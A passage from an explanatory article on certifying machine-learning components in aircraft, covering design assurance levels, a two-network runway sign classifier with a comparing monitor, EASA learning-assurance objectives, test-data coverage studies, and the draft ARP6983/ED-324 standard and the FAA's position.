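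Otherwise the argument is sound, but only because level D does not require the checks that fail. The faulty network with the 2 and the 5 could pass at level D if the engineer chose the same two tests. Ordinary level D software could contain the same fault and also pass, since nobody has to measure its coverage either, but an engineer who becomes suspicious of ordinary software can read it. Dmitriev and colleagues themselves say that finding unintended functions in a network takes additional work, and level D does not require that work. This is tolerable because a failure at level D has only minor effects.

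Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, then applied the argument to a network that detects airport signs in camera images. The network only assists the pilots, who keep watching for signs themselves. A talk on this work, *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, acknowledged that there was still no recognised way to get even a low-criticality network approved.

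### Two networks for level C

The same sign detector would be level C if it warned the crew or braked automatically when the aircraft was about to cross a holding position without permission. Level C includes the objectives that a network cannot meet, so the level D argument is not enough by itself. *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) proposes compensating for the missing checks through system design.

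*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) puts this into practice with two networks that run in parallel. The networks have different structures, and separate people developed them in different programming languages, using images from different flight simulators. A monitor compares their answers and blocks the output if they name different signs or place the sign in clearly different positions. The researchers argue that with this protection, each network needs to meet only level D, while the system as a whole meets level C.

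They analysed 23 objectives that level C adds. By their count, they met 14 directly and covered 4 by testing the model instead of the final executable code. They justified the remaining 5 by the use of two networks and a monitor. Four of those five are the familiar failures:

- identifying derived low-level requirements
- tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones
- covering the low-level requirements with tests
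- statement coverage

The fifth objective concerns data and control coupling. According to the detailed analysis, traditional methods would work for it, but the study did not include them.

A monitor can catch faults that the tests miss. If a correct version of the two-neuron network ran beside the faulty one, the two would output 0.9 and 1.8 for the input (0.9, 0), and the monitor would block the result because the outputs differ. The monitor would not help if both networks had the same fault. The researchers tried to prevent this by developing their two networks separately, but both learned from simulated images and could be wrong about something that the simulators leave out.

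The monitor's limit on position is also generous. It accepts two predicted positions if the area they share is at least 32% of the total area they cover. The researchers chose this figure to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, rather than to catch a given share of errors. They left a version for fully autonomous taxiing, which would be level A or B, to future work.

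## Assembling the evidence for a learned component

Dmitriev and colleagues tried to fit neural networks into the existing standards, while European regulators have asked for new kinds of evidence where the old checks fail. EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (Issue 02, March 2024) gives the fullest account of this evidence. Its central idea is learning assurance, the planned actions that give confidence that a trained component meets its requirements and handles unseen data.

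### The status of EASA's guidance

The concept paper is not a regulation. For now, EASA applies the paper's objectives to individual projects through special conditions and similar documents, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

EASA will initially accept models trained on labelled examples only at level C or below, and models trained on unlabelled data only at level D. It will not accept a model that keeps learning in service. It also rules out lowering the level of any item inside an ML constituent, which is one or more trained models together with their data processing. That rule appears to conflict with the argument made by the designers of the two-network sign detector that each network needed to meet only level D in a level C system.

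In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. According to the trade news site Unmanned Airspace, the specifications cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to incorporate them into the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment, adding reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI, and systems that operate with a person far away or with nobody present. The objectives described below come from Issue 02, and the final rules may change them.

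### Requirements, operating conditions and data

The company first writes requirements for the ML constituent. For the airport sign detector, these might state which signs it must recognise, how often it may be wrong and what it should do with an image it was not designed for. The company also defines the operational design domain (ODD), the ranges of conditions, such as distance, light and rain, in which the component is meant to work. Experts review the parameters, their ranges and how they depend on each other. Any derived requirements go back to the safety assessment, as they did for the failed wheel-speed sensor.

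Written requirements can specify less of the behaviour here than they did for the spoilers. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledged that it may be difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully through requirements. The programmer knew from "above 72 knots" exactly where the boundary was, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make up a sign. Labelled images supply that information, so a wrong label does the same damage as a wrong expected result in a test.

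The company therefore writes requirements for the data too, and divides the data into three sets. The team uses the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to choose between models, and keeps the test set aside until the end. In safety-related applications, the test set must not share any data points with the other two. If poor results send the team back to change the model, the old test set may no longer count as independent, and the team may have to collect a new one. Engineers must be able to trace every data set back to its source and repeat each operation on it. This restores some traceability, although it links data to its origins rather than weights to requirements.

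### Testing the trained model

Objective LM-10 calls for requirements-based verification of the trained model, with an analysis to confirm that the tests cover every requirement. DO-178C has similar objectives, but the pass criterion is different for a learned model. A spoiler test has one right answer, whereas the sign detector can misread some signs and still meet its requirement, provided that it does so rarely enough.

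The company must therefore show how far the error rate in service could exceed the rate it measured, which EASA calls providing "quantifiable generalisation bounds" (LM-04). One classical bound in the concept paper holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

> gap < √((d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

N is the number of training examples, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family of models could sort into two classes in every possible way. Suppose d is one million, which is modest for a modern network. With a million examples, the bound on the gap is about 83 percentage points, which is useless. Reducing it to one point would take about 124 billion examples.

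EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks, and points instead to bounds based on the test set, which do not depend on the size of the network. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 23,000 independent test images give 99% confidence that the true error rate is no more than one percentage point above the measured one. Narrowing that margin to a tenth of a point takes about 2.3 million images. The result assumes that the images are independent, which consecutive frames of one video are not, and that they follow the same distribution as the conditions the aircraft will meet.

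Two further objectives deal with disturbances. LM-12 requires the team to check that small variations, such as sensor noise, do not disrupt the output anywhere in the ODD. LM-13 requires tests under adverse conditions, which include fog and snow, inputs from outside the ODD, and adversarial cases.

The adversarial cases depart from DO-178C because, as EASA describes them, they are not based on the requirements. This is reasonable, since a sign with a few altered pixels is still the same sign, so the engineer already knows the right answer.

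### From the trained model to the aircraft

Engineers then convert the trained model into an inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware. They may remove parts needed only for training or switch to simpler arithmetic. If a change affects the model's behaviour, they must repeat the earlier verification.

The code that runs the model still falls under DO-178C, because objective IMP-05 refers developers to AMC 20-115D. At level C, the loops in the two-neuron example would need requirements, tests and statement coverage, which cover the arithmetic but not the weights. Existing hardware guidance also does not address the peculiarities of graphics processors, on which many networks run.

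The team next compares the inference model with the trained model and repeats the performance, stability and robustness checks on the inference model. Objective IMP-11 then calls for requirements-based tests of the whole ML constituent, on its target hardware and connected to surrounding systems, including its sensors. EASA recommends requirements-based testing for the trained model but considers it necessary for the ML constituent.

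### What takes the place of structural coverage

The process ends with three objectives for checking that verification was complete: DM-08 for the data, LM-16 for the trained model and IMP-12 for the integrated constituent. EASA says that checking the data and the learning process in this way supports confidence that the model has no unintended behaviour, as structural coverage does for ordinary code.

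| Purpose under DO-178C | Closest counterpart for the trained model |
|---|---|
| Confirm that every requirement has enough tests | The same analysis (LM-10, LM-16, IMP-12) |
| Find intended behaviour that no test exercised | Coverage of the whole ODD by the test data (DM-08), performance over all pairs of ODD parameters (LM-16, IMP-12), stability across the ODD (LM-16) |
| Find code that no requirement asked for | No direct counterpart; ODD coverage and explanations of the model's behaviour help |

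The last row is the weak one because ODD coverage is measured against a list of conditions that people wrote, so it can find an unintended function only if one of the chosen inputs happens to trigger it. Structural coverage is measured on the program itself and can lead an engineer to, for example, a maintenance mode that nobody had mentioned.

An engineer can understand a gap in the coverage of operating conditions, which is a clear advantage over neuron coverage. If the test data contain no distant signs in heavy rain, the engineer knows what images to collect and what the right answers are.

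### Covering all pairs of parameters

LM-16 calls for an evaluation of performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". In combinatorial testing, this normally means that every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of every other parameter.

Suppose the sign detector's ODD has four parameters (distance, light, visibility and rain), each divided into five values numbered 0 to 4. There are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 combinations. There are six ways to choose two parameters, and each choice has 25 pairs of values, which makes 150 pairs of values in total.

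One test contains six pairs, so covering them all takes at least 25 tests, and 25 are enough. The engineer takes each of the 25 combinations of distance and light, then sets

- visibility = distance + light
- rain = distance + 2 × light

and keeps only the remainder after dividing by five. Distance 3 and light 4, for example, give visibility 2 and rain 1. Every pair then appears exactly once.

The 25 tests cover every pair of values but at most 100 of the 500 possible triples, because each test contains only four triples. Suppose that the detector misreads distant signs in weak light when the rain is moderate. Only one test combines the greatest distance (4) with the weakest light (0), and the formula sets its rain to the heaviest value (4), so the tests miss the fault.

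One image per test would also provide very little information about an error rate, so in practice each of the 25 combinations needs many images. The applicant decides how finely to divide each parameter, and a coarse division, such as splitting light into only "day" and "night", makes full coverage much easier to reach but much less informative.

The most serious gap in coverage is a parameter that nobody listed. If nobody thought of frost on the camera lens, the detector could pass all 625 combinations with a clean lens and fail when the lens is frosted. DM-08 includes a reassessment of the ODD, and expert review may catch the omission, but it will not show up in any coverage figure. Coverage analysis under DO-178C likewise cannot reveal a function missing from both the requirements and the code.

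### Coverage studies on collision avoidance

EASA does not specify how complete the test data must be or how to measure that completeness. Researchers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, have tried to fill the gap using experimental systems that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, aim to cover every relevant combination of all the parameters, a stricter target than covering pairs. Their system, VerticalCAS, has five parameters, including the difference in altitude, which they divided into 100 ranges, and the time until the aircraft are closest, which they divided into 60. They then removed combinations that are impossible or pose no danger, which reduced the space to be verified by roughly 60%. For example, aircraft far apart in altitude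 cannot collide if they will be closest in only a few seconds.

Stefani and colleagues checked the remaining combinations against 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. A combination counts as covered if at least one row falls inside it, and the method lists the empty ones so that engineers can simulate them. They say that covering a combination does not guarantee correct behaviour there.

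In a companion study, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) considered whether the data occur in the right proportions. They first examined the chi-squared test, one of the methods EASA suggests for comparing data with an expected distribution, and found it unsuitable for large data sets.

With enough data, a chi-squared test can reject a dataset over a difference that hardly matters. Suppose a parameter has ten ranges that should each hold 10% of the data, but one holds 10.1% and another 9.9%. With 10,000 data points, the chi-squared statistic is 0.2, far below the usual rejection threshold of 16.9. With two million, it is 40, and the test rejects the data.

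The researchers therefore adopted two other measures, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the proportions of the data and not the amount. Here it is about 0.00001. They propose calling any value below 0.05 excellent, but stress that such thresholds are engineering guidance and not regulatory limits. Their method also checks each parameter separately, so data could pass with every parameter well distributed but dangerous combinations missing. A check of combinations therefore follows.

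Collision avoidance is a favourable case because it has few parameters, all numerical, and its networks often approximate a large table of advice that engineers have already computed, so the right answer for any input is available. A vision system has no such table, and no short list of numbers describes everything that might appear behind an airport sign.

### The draft international standard

EASA's guidance does not bind regulators elsewhere, and manufacturers want one standard that all regulators accept, as they have for ordinary software. SAE International, a US-based standards organisation, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one. The committee is called G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE.

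The committee first reviewed the existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), also known as AIR6988 or ER-022. Besides the loss of traceability, it found that training data take over part of the role of explicit requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues cite two more problems from the same document. Gaps in the training data can cause unintended behaviour that is hard to find with conventional testing, and a component whose performance is stated in probabilities has to work alongside deterministic conventional systems.

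The committee's draft standard, ARP6983/ED-324, adds a layer for the ML constituent between the standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware, as EASA's guidance does, and leaves DO-178C unchanged below it. The draft covers data, model design, training and verification. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the first issue would apply only to models trained offline on labelled examples and to nothing above level C. It leaves out human factors and information security. A second issue would cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

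Agreement on ED-324 has been slow. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's WG-114 web page still listed the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

### The FAA and the finished model

The FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects. When an applicant proposes a use for machine learning, the applicant and the FAA work out what evidence would satisfy the existing rules and record it in an "issue paper". Like EASA, the FAA is starting with models that do not change during operation.

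The best-known case is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins chose the function because it is simple and only gives advice, which puts it at level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins described the network and its ODD, the training data and procedure, and test results against the requirements. The FAA then approved an issue paper on how such evidence could show compliance. The case offers little guidance for harder ones, since the pilot can ignore the advice and the original algorithm presumably supplies correct answers for comparison.

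The FAA also has doubts about the draft standard, which it thinks concentrates on how developers build a model at the expense of evaluating the finished one. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, say that it wants requirements and specific evidence for six characteristics of the deployed model:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- its behaviour inside and outside the ODD
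- its expected error
- the statistical confidence in its output
- its sensitivity to changes in the input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

The FAA reportedly uses "unintended behavior" to mean a model's behaviour on inputs outside its ODD, which is narrower than the meaning in DO-178C. The two-neuron network with the 2 and the 5 gave wrong outputs for valid inputs, so under the FAA's definition its fault would count as an error in the intended behaviour, and accuracy tests would have to find it.

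The committee disputes that its draft neglects the product. In their presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE call the approach performance-based, with system-level requirements for performance, data quality and process. They also argue that the limits on software level and types of learning contain the risk while experience is scarce, and that the amount of evidence required rises with the severity of a failure's effects.

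The FAA is right that a well-documented process can still produce a poor model, but some facts about a model cannot be learned by examining it afterwards. The calculation with 23,000 test images is valid only if the team kept those images out of training and drew them from realistic conditions, and only records of the process can establish that. Most of the FAA's characteristics also have counterparts in EASA's objectives, so the two agencies seem to disagree more about emphasis than about which evidence matters.

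### Approvals so far

The Collins issue paper is an agreement about evidence, not a product approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing in about 2025, expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of that year. The Swiss company Daedalean was working with the US manufacturer Avidyne on PilotEye, which uses a camera and a neural network to recognise objects. Warwick reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that Daedalean anticipated certification by the end of 2024 or early 2025. It is unclear whether either forecast came true, and there seems to be no public register of approved learned components.
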